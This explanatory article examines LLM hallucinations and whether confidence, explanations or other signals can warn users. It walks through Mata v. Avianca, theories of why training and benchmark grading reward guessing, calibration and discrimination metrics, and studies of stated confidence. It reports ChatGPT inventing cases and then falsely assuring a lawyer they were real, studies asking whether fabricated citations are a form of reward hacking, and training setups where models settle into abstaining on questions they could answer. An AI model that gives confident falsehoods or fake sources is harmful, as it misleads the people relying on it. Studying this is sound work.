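# Can explanations warn users when an AI answer is wrong?

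## What is a hallucination, and why does it come without a warning?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting likely continuations of what a user has typed. Some of that text is wrong or invented but reads as fluently as the rest. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. In one of the best-known examples, *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit in a federal court in New York, a lawyer filed papers citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, it said yes.

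The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) traces how this happened. Roberto Mata claimed that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight, and the airline asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. Schwartz's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He first asked it to argue the point, and it replied with general statements of law but no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT supplied them. Six of the decisions he later gave the court did not exist. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, came with a reporter citation, a docket number and the names of three real federal appeals judges.

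Schwartz could not find the full text of *Varghese* and supposed that it might be unpublished. In May 2023 he gave the court screenshots of an exchange in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT answered that its cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. His affidavit implied that this answer had misled him. In a later declaration, he said the exchange took place after the court had threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm. On either account, ChatGPT's assurance was worthless because it was false and came from the same system that had invented the case.

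### What the word covers

A hallucination is output that presents false or unsupported content as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations slightly more narrowly, as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The definition here is broader because "unsupported" also covers claims that happen to be true but for which the model had no basis.

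The definition covers several kinds of failure. A fabrication is something that does not exist, such as *Varghese*. A factual error misrepresents something real. For example, the text of *Varghese* cited *In re Rimstat*, a real decision about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct, as authority on bankruptcy stays. A model can also contradict a document the user has supplied, for instance by reversing a finding in a report it was meant to summarise. Researchers often use a coarser division, described in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), between "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. In the paper's intrinsic example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

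These failures need different checks. A search exposes a fabrication in seconds, but a user has to read the decision to catch the misuse of *Rimstat* and go back to the supplied document to catch a contradiction.

"Hallucination" is the standard term, but it has critics. In people, a hallucination is a perceptual experience, and Kalai and colleagues note that language models' errors are fundamentally different. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient offers in good faith, and some philosophers prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk indifferent to truth.

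### The missing warning

A reader could have caught the errors in *Mata*. Anyone who looked up the citation for *Varghese* would have found a different case, and a lawyer used to federal appeals might not have needed to look it up. Castel called the decision's legal analysis "gibberish" and pointed out that the decision begins with a wrongful-death claim by Susan Varghese but continues with the complaint of Anish Varghese, who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Another of the invented decisions cited itself as precedent. But Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and he had only excerpts when he wrote his brief. He told the court that he had taken the case captions, the judges' names and the detailed legal analysis as signs of reliability.

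So anyone who checks the answer can see the error, but nothing in the answer indicates that it needs checking. Verifying every statement would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save. The user lacks a warning signal, which is anything shown or computed with an answer and meant to be different when the answer is wrong.

Four kinds of signal could warn a user that an answer is wrong. The first is an explanation, which is the supporting text a model gives for an answer, whether or not it describes how the model arrived there. A model writes a reasoning trace before its final answer and a post-hoc explanation once the answer is fixed. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly reports what led to the answer. The second signal is confidence, expressed as a probability or a phrase such as "I am fairly sure". Its most direct form is abstention, in which the model declines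 to answer or says it does not know. The third is sources, meaning the citations and links that come with an answer. The fourth is measurements that a developer can take but the user does not normally see, such as how much the answers vary when the same question is asked repeatedly, or the pattern of activity the question produces inside the model.

Schwartz had the first three in some form. ChatGPT gave him legal reasoning, citations and a firm assurance, and all of them looked much as they would have for a genuine case. A candidate signal therefore has to pass two tests. First, it must differ between right and wrong answers, which researchers assess through calibration (whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time) and discrimination (how well the signal separates the two). Second, people who see the signal must catch more errors than people who do not.

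### Why training on text leaves errors

Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, propose an explanation for why a system that has learned from mostly accurate text still states falsehoods. Many later studies start from their account, and they published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. The explanation has two parts, one for each main stage of training.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Nobody labels the statements in that text as true or false. Kalai and colleagues prove that even if the text contains no errors, a well-trained model will still generate some.

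The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now build a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and ask of each item whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as the judge: count an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

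err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_judge is the share of test items that the model misjudges. The term |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down.

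As a rough intuition, suppose the model gives many valid statements so little probability that they fall below the cut-off for being classified as valid. If the model is calibrated, the total probability it gives to all statements below the cut-off must still be about right. Almost all of those statements are false, so when the model generates one, it is usually false.

Models rarely get spelling, grammar or matching brackets wrong, because these follow patterns that recur millions of times. Arbitrary facts follow no such pattern, so a model cannot judge statements about them. OpenAI compares learning these facts to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, which no algorithm, however advanced, could learn to do from the pictures.

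Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many errors to expect on facts of this sort. In a sample from a large population, the share of observations that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. By the same logic, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts correction terms, which come to two percentage points with 364 wrong dates per person and a hundred million training examples. That leaves 18% before any allowance for δ. Models seldom make mistakes on facts that appear many times, such as Einstein's birthday and the capitals of countries.

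The same argument partly explains why hallucinations come without a warning. In a sentence that gives someone's birthday, the form is regular but the date is arbitrary. The model learns the form from many examples, so it gets the form right even when the date is wrong. Legal citations also follow a pattern that is easy to learn (volume, reporter, page, court and year), so a well-formed citation is no evidence that the case exists. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all in the requested format and all wrong.

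None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues prove only that a calibrated predictor of text must make errors. Their proof does not explain why the later stage of training, which developers use partly to remove such errors, does not teach models to say "I don't know."

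### Why grading rewards a guess

In that later stage, post-training, developers use human ratings, example answers and automatic rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant. They then compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero, even for a blind guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

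OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model two points ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for a reply such as "I don't know", while the tenth gave only partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same scoring in four widely used tests, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It adds that developers also train models on GSM8K's questions and give zero reward for any reply without the right number.

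That addition matters because benchmarks otherwise affect a model's behaviour only indirectly. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations; they influence developers, who choose data, methods and models by their scores. *KARL* (2026), a study of how to train models to recognise the limits of their knowledge, includes an experiment that uses the scoring rule itself as the training signal. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The model became more accurate, including on other sets of questions, but, as predicted, it also stopped abstaining altogether and hallucinated at a high rate.

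Kalai and colleagues propose changing how mainstream benchmarks are scored and stating the new rule in each question. The question would include a confidence threshold t and the points for each response. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points.

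Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this with 4,326 SimpleQA questions on four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rule stated in the question, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried, including zero, where the second answer was used to pick the better response.

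The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so a program that always declined to answer would have beaten them.

### Objections and later tests

The rarity argument does not fully explain cases like *Mata*. Published works tend to turn up in many places, such as authors' web pages, reference lists and announcements, so few of them should appear only once in the training text. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They reply that their bound is a minimum, so other causes can push the hallucination rate above it, and they suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

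Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, examined post-training as another possible cause. The study put 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some fresh from pretraining and some from later stages. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. A separate condition that asked only for a longer answer showed that length did not explain the whole effect. Similarly, ChatGPT cited no cases in its first reply to Schwartz, then gave fake ones as soon as he asked for cases.

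It is less clear whether the reward is to blame. Naboulsi preregistered a prediction that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, but this did not happen. Models that have learned to follow instructions may produce citations merely because someone asks for them. An experimenter would have to vary the reward during training to tell the two explanations apart. Still, post-training seems to add many citation errors of its own, which does not fit well with the view that pretraining creates the errors and post-training merely fails to remove them.

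*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) casts doubt on stated thresholds as a remedy. Moon tested them on twelve versions of small open models, using two sets of general-knowledge questions. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised that to 91%. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models responded to the wording much more than to the threshold. They still barely reacted to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, so that they had only to compare two numbers.

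These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and were much smaller than the four in the *Nature* study, which did respond to some extent. They also had not been trained under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend, so the result does not refute the argument about incentives. But it is evidence that stating the rule will not be enough, and it shows that a model can abstain very often without being able to identify which questions it would get wrong.

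Penalizing errors during training, the obvious next step, can teach a model to abstain too often. *KARL* also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, the model was wrong so often that abstaining earned a higher reward than trying, and it settled into abstaining before it could discover the answers it was capable of giving. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and notes that several other groups have run into it, although some have reported success with three-valued rewards. OpenAI's straightforward fix of punishing confident errors more than uncertainty is a sound way to grade models, but it is difficult to use in training.

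Kalai and colleagues note a further limit: users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that behaves well under an explicit rule may not do so in ordinary use. They also note that classifying answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912", which might be the most useful reply.

### How often current models are wrong

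The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a test that scores errors in much the way Kalai and colleagues recommend. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version: 6,000 difficult questions with short, exact answers on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The models have no web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. A grading model then sorts each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Since October 2026 the company has used version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

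The test yields three measures. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. The rest are questions it answers only partially or not at all.

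As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting leads on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers must be wrong, which leaves 9% partial or unanswered. Setting partial answers aside, the model answers 91 questions in a hundred and gets 12 of those wrong, or about 13%. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of the 21 questions it does not get right, about 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the last number could be off by several points.)

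The table compares this with three models from the test's launch in November 2025. The last two columns and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
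| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), 2026 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |

Models have improved a lot in a year, and if anything the table understates the improvement, because easy questions were removed. At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and that the best net score was 4.8.

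The table also shows that the hallucination rate alone can be misleading. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, yet answers from the two models were almost equally likely to be wrong. Haiku declined to answer much more often, but it also got far fewer questions right.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the current list, 4%. That shows impressive restraint compared with 57%, but a model can achieve it with quite modest knowledge. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon can have answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, which has fewer than two billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. If a model with that rate knew 5% of the answers, about 60% of the answers it gave would be wrong. A program that always abstained would have a rate of zero and a net score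 of zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

Kalai and colleagues wanted penalties for errors in the rankings that developers care about, and this has happened to some extent. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 of the test is one of nine that make up the company's general index of model ability. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the test, is instructed to abstain when unsure, but it still gives a wrong answer in more than half of the cases where it lacks the right one. In those cases, the user does not get the simplest warning a model can give, which is to abstain, so any warning has to come from something else that accompanies the answer.

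## How is a warning signal judged?

To test a warning signal, a researcher needs the signal's value for each answer in a sample and a verdict on whether that answer is right. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that most benchmarks already supply both. Yet they found no report of calibration in the public documents for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several measures are in common use, and a signal can score perfectly on one of them and still be useless as a warning.

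### Calibration

The usual measure of how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 510 (85%) are right, and 400 answers at 60% confidence, of which 200 (50%) are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

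The measured gap between confidence and accuracy depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. For example, an AI might give 50 answers at 81% confidence and get 45 right, then give 50 at 89% confidence and get 36 right. In a single bin, the answers average 85% confidence and 81% accuracy, a gap of 4 points. In separate bins, the gaps are 9 and 17 points, which average 13.

A worse problem is that a calibrated model can still fail to warn users. A model that is right 95% of the time and adds "95% sure" to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its wrong answers carry the same number as its right ones. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, notes that any model can look calibrated by always stating its average accuracy.

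Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that penalised miscalibrated confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but it got no better at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. It had mostly learned to switch between a few frequently used confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

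### The Brier score

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. In its modern form it is the average squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

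Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer contributes 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one 0.81. If an answer's true chance of being right is q and the model states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. A model therefore does best by stating the true chance. Someone guessing among four options should say 25%, which scores 0.1875 on average, the baseline that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, set for the models they tested.

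In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster with no skill could have said 30% every time and scored 0.21. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095, because they departed from 30% in the right direction. (Brier's original scale doubles both scores.) Brier also warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. The most useful forecasts are generally near 0% or 100%.

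*EpiCaR* (2026), a study of training models to recognise what they do not know, notes that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the model's overall accuracy. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy, so it is zero when the model's confidence is always the same.

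The split matters when comparing models. The model that always gives 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475, all of it uncertainty. Suppose a weaker model gives 90% confidence on half its answers and 30% on the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. Its overall accuracy is 60%, its uncertainty is 0.24 and its resolution is 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.15, about three times worse. But only the weaker model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

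### Discrimination

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of one group a test picks out against the share of the other group it picks out by mistake, as the cut-off moves. There is a simpler reading, which *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* (1982) set out for radiologists comparing diseased and healthy patients. Applied to answers, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

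AUROC = P(right scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Suppose three right answers have confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.5. Matching each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1. For the model whose confidence is always 95%, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. The weaker model with two confidence levels has an AUROC of 0.81.

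Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on whether they match how often the answers are right. That is a fair objection if a user has to decide whether "80%" is good enough. For a warning, though, it matters more that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that rescaling the scores leaves AUROC unchanged as long as their order stays the same. A developer can therefore correct inflated confidence afterwards, using answers already marked right or wrong, but no rescaling can separate answers that all have the same score.

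### Why flags on an accurate system are mostly false alarms

A developer turns a score into a warning by picking a cut-off and flagging every answer on the wrong side of it. How much a user should trust a flag then depends on how often the system is wrong.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a flag marks 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It marks 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only about 30% of the 135 flagged answers are wrong. The 865 unflagged answers still include 10 wrong ones.

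In general, if a share w of the answers is wrong, and the flag marks a share h of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, then

share of flags deserved = wh / (wh + (1 − w)f)

The table keeps the same flag and changes only the number of wrong answers.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Flags | Deserved flags | Share deserved | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 400 | 89% | 100 of 550 |
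| 200 | 240 | 160 | 67% | 40 of 760 |
| 50 | 135 | 40 | 30% | 10 of 865 |
| 10 | 107 | 8 | 7% | 2 of 893 |

Most of the flags are false alarms when fewer than one answer in nine is wrong. The AUROC does not show this, because it is 0.85 in every row. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) criticised AUROC in radiology for the same reason, and added that it does not account for the different consequences of a missed disease and a false alarm.

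Doctors have long known this problem from diagnostic tests. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes a test that detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 80% of healthy people. When half the population has the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but when 5% have it, only 19% of positive results are correct. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* explains that the usual mistake is to confuse the chance that someone with the disease tests positive with the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease.

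The same arithmetic can make a weak detector of hallucinations look strong. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports a detector that flagged 56.9% of wrong answers and 29.7% of right ones, and 85.2% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The paper attributes that high figure to the test set, where wrong answers outnumbered right ones three to one. Flagging every answer would have yielded 75%. On a system that is wrong 5% of the time, about 9% of the answers the same detector flagged would be wrong.

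*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes a case with a realistic error rate. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim in the answers with passages from European guidelines. Over repeated runs, the smaller model flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines. A manual audit, with a doctor confirming the errors, found that 284 (47%) were real hallucinations. Most of the others agreed with the guidelines, and the rest matched another source or a different version of the guidelines.

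To estimate how many errors the checker had missed, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. The sample implied about 452 errors among the 14,274 accepted claims, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. On the central estimate, about 5% of all the claims were wrong, and the checker caught 39% of the errors. It flagged only about 2% of the sound claims, compared with 10% in the worked example, but more than half of its flags were still false alarms.

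A warning flag can be useful even when most of the answers it flags are right. In the worked example, a reader who checks only flagged answers finds one error in every three or four checks, compared with one in twenty when checking at random. A reader who rejects every flagged answer loses 95 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. The flag is therefore much more useful to someone who can easily check an answer than to someone who can only accept or reject it.

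### Measuring what people do

Even a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones well helps only if people act on it. Many experiments report how often participants agree with the AI, or how often they switch to its answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found each of these measures in eight. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. Suppose that 80 of 100 AI answers are right. Someone who accepts exactly those 80 and someone who accepts 80 at random both agree with the AI 80% of the time, but the second person accepts 16 wrong answers on average.

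An experimenter has to report both how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Reporting only one rate can mislead, since a feature that made people distrust every answer would eliminate overreliance but also make them reject right answers. Thirteen of the experiments in the review measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance.

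Here is an invented example. Without some new feature, people accept 45% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. With it, they accept 75% and 55%. Both rates have risen by 30 points, so people have become more willing to accept any answer and no better at telling which ones deserve it. Whether the feature seems to help depends on the mix of answers the experimenter chose:

| Share of AI answers that are right | Correct judgements without the feature | Correct judgements with it | Share of accepted answers that are wrong, with it |
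|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 51% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 42% |
| 80% | 51% | 69% | 15% |

A judgement is correct here if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. If the AI is usually right, a feature that leads people to accept more of the AI's answers improves their decisions without warning them about the wrong ones. An experiment on such a system would show a gain of 18 points.

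The last column, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, also needs careful reading. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call this share "false trust" and measured it with half of the answers wrong by design, so their percentages do not carry over to a system that is wrong less often. The share can also fall while overreliance grows. Suppose there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and acceptance rises from 50% to 80% for right answers and from 40% to 60% for wrong ones. The share then drops from 44% to 43%, although people accept 50% more wrong answers.

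Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates the two effects. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to people taking advice from an AI. With H for the acceptance rate of right answers, F for that of wrong answers, and z for the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, the usual formulas are

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

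bias = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A negative bias means that users tend to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. In the invented example, the feature leaves discrimination at 0.55 but moves bias from 0.4 to −0.4.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction based on results. It compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but on the best occasions. Suppose the person gets 78 decisions in 100 right, this ideal gets 86, and an ideal decision-maker who can also choose how often to follow the AI gets 90. The person then loses four decisions by following the AI too often or too rarely, and eight by following it on the wrong occasions. A good warning should reduce the second kind of loss.

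Many experiments also ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Researchers can then count how often people who were initially wrong switch to a correct AI answer (relative AI reliance) and how often people who were initially right keep their answer when the AI is wrong (relative self-reliance). These measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI in those cases.

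The method suits tasks such as classifying an image, where everyone can form a first opinion, though it leaves out cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong. It suits chatbots less well, because people often ask them about things they have no opinion on yet. Schwartz, for example, had no case of his own to compare with *Varghese*. For users in his position, an experimenter can still measure how often they accept right and wrong answers with and without the signal.

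## Does stated confidence pick out wrong answers?

Stated confidence is the easiest warning signal to obtain, because a user or developer only has to ask for it. In their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues added the same instruction to every question, telling the model to give its answer along with the probability that it was correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. On this scale, 50 meant a coin flip and 25 meant a blind guess among four options.

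Other prompts show the model its finished answer and ask how likely it is to be right, ask for a forecast before the model tries the question, or offer phrases from "very low" to "very high" in place of numbers. Even small changes of wording affect the stated confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, took two models' answers to 99 trivia questions and asked for confidence in the same answers again, using equivalent prompts. The scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 80%, so a warning based on that cut-off would appear or disappear for those answers because a developer had rephrased the request.

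Early research on the method was fairly hopeful. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) asked models whether a proposed answer was true, measured the probability they gave to "true", and found that models can express calibrated confidence under suitable prompts. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that stated confidence tends to be too high, possibly because models imitate how people talk about certainty, though more capable models did better.

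### Scores on finished answers

ConfidenceBench tests 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions are private, which keeps them out of training data, and are of four kinds: puzzles about moving objects, calculations in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong option, requests for a particular word in a well-known book, and questions that almost nobody could answer, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model was given all the questions three times.

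Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline of 0.1875. Gemini was more accurate, with 82.7% right to Claude's 76.0%, but Claude was slightly better calibrated, with a lower Brier score before rounding and a lower expected calibration error. The human baseline was a single volunteer, who got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105. This person had internet access and exactly one minute per question, so the result is weak evidence of how people compare with models.

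Accuracy also affects the Brier score, so it helps to compare each model's score with the score it would get by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. For Claude Opus 4.6, that constant confidence would score 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18. Its actual score was better, at 0.103, so the changes in its confidence carried information about whether its answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.251 and would have done slightly better, at 0.244, with constant confidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, which narrowly missed the guessing baseline but beat its constant-confidence score of 0.22, so missing the baseline does not prove that a model's confidence is useless.

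However, these scores partly reflect the kind of question. On the unanswerable questions, the stronger models' stated confidence dropped to about 25%, which was still too low because they guessed right more often than that. On the calculations, nearly all models were confident and right. But few users need a warning that a chatbot cannot know the colour of a kiosk. It is harder to identify the wrong answers among questions that look equally answerable.

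At its best, stated confidence picks out wrong answers very well. In the trivia study, confidence that the model stated along with its answer had an AUROC of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.919 for GPT-5 on 108 medical judgements. But Claude Sonnet 5 made only eight mistakes on the trivia questions and DeepSeek Flash only nine, so a handful of different answers could change their AUROCs considerably.

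A larger study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), found much weaker separation between right and wrong answers. It tested eight models on four sets of questions, some of them at the limit of what experts can answer. AUROC ranged from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.77 across combinations of model, questions and prompt. On one set, Gemma 4 31B gave more than 98% of its answers a confidence of 100.

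Results for the GPT-6 models also vary from task to task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had models judge whether texts contained hallucinations. GPT-6 Sol's average confidence was 16 percentage points above its accuracy, and GPT-6 Luna's was 18 points above. On specialist examination questions in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were too low. The model made only four errors in Spanish and four in English. Flagging answers with a probability below 90% caught seven of the eight errors but also flagged 75 right answers, so only about one flag in twelve marked an error. Eight errors are too few to measure how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, but even a fairly good signal can be expected to flag mostly right answers when a model is very accurate.

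### When every answer gets 98%

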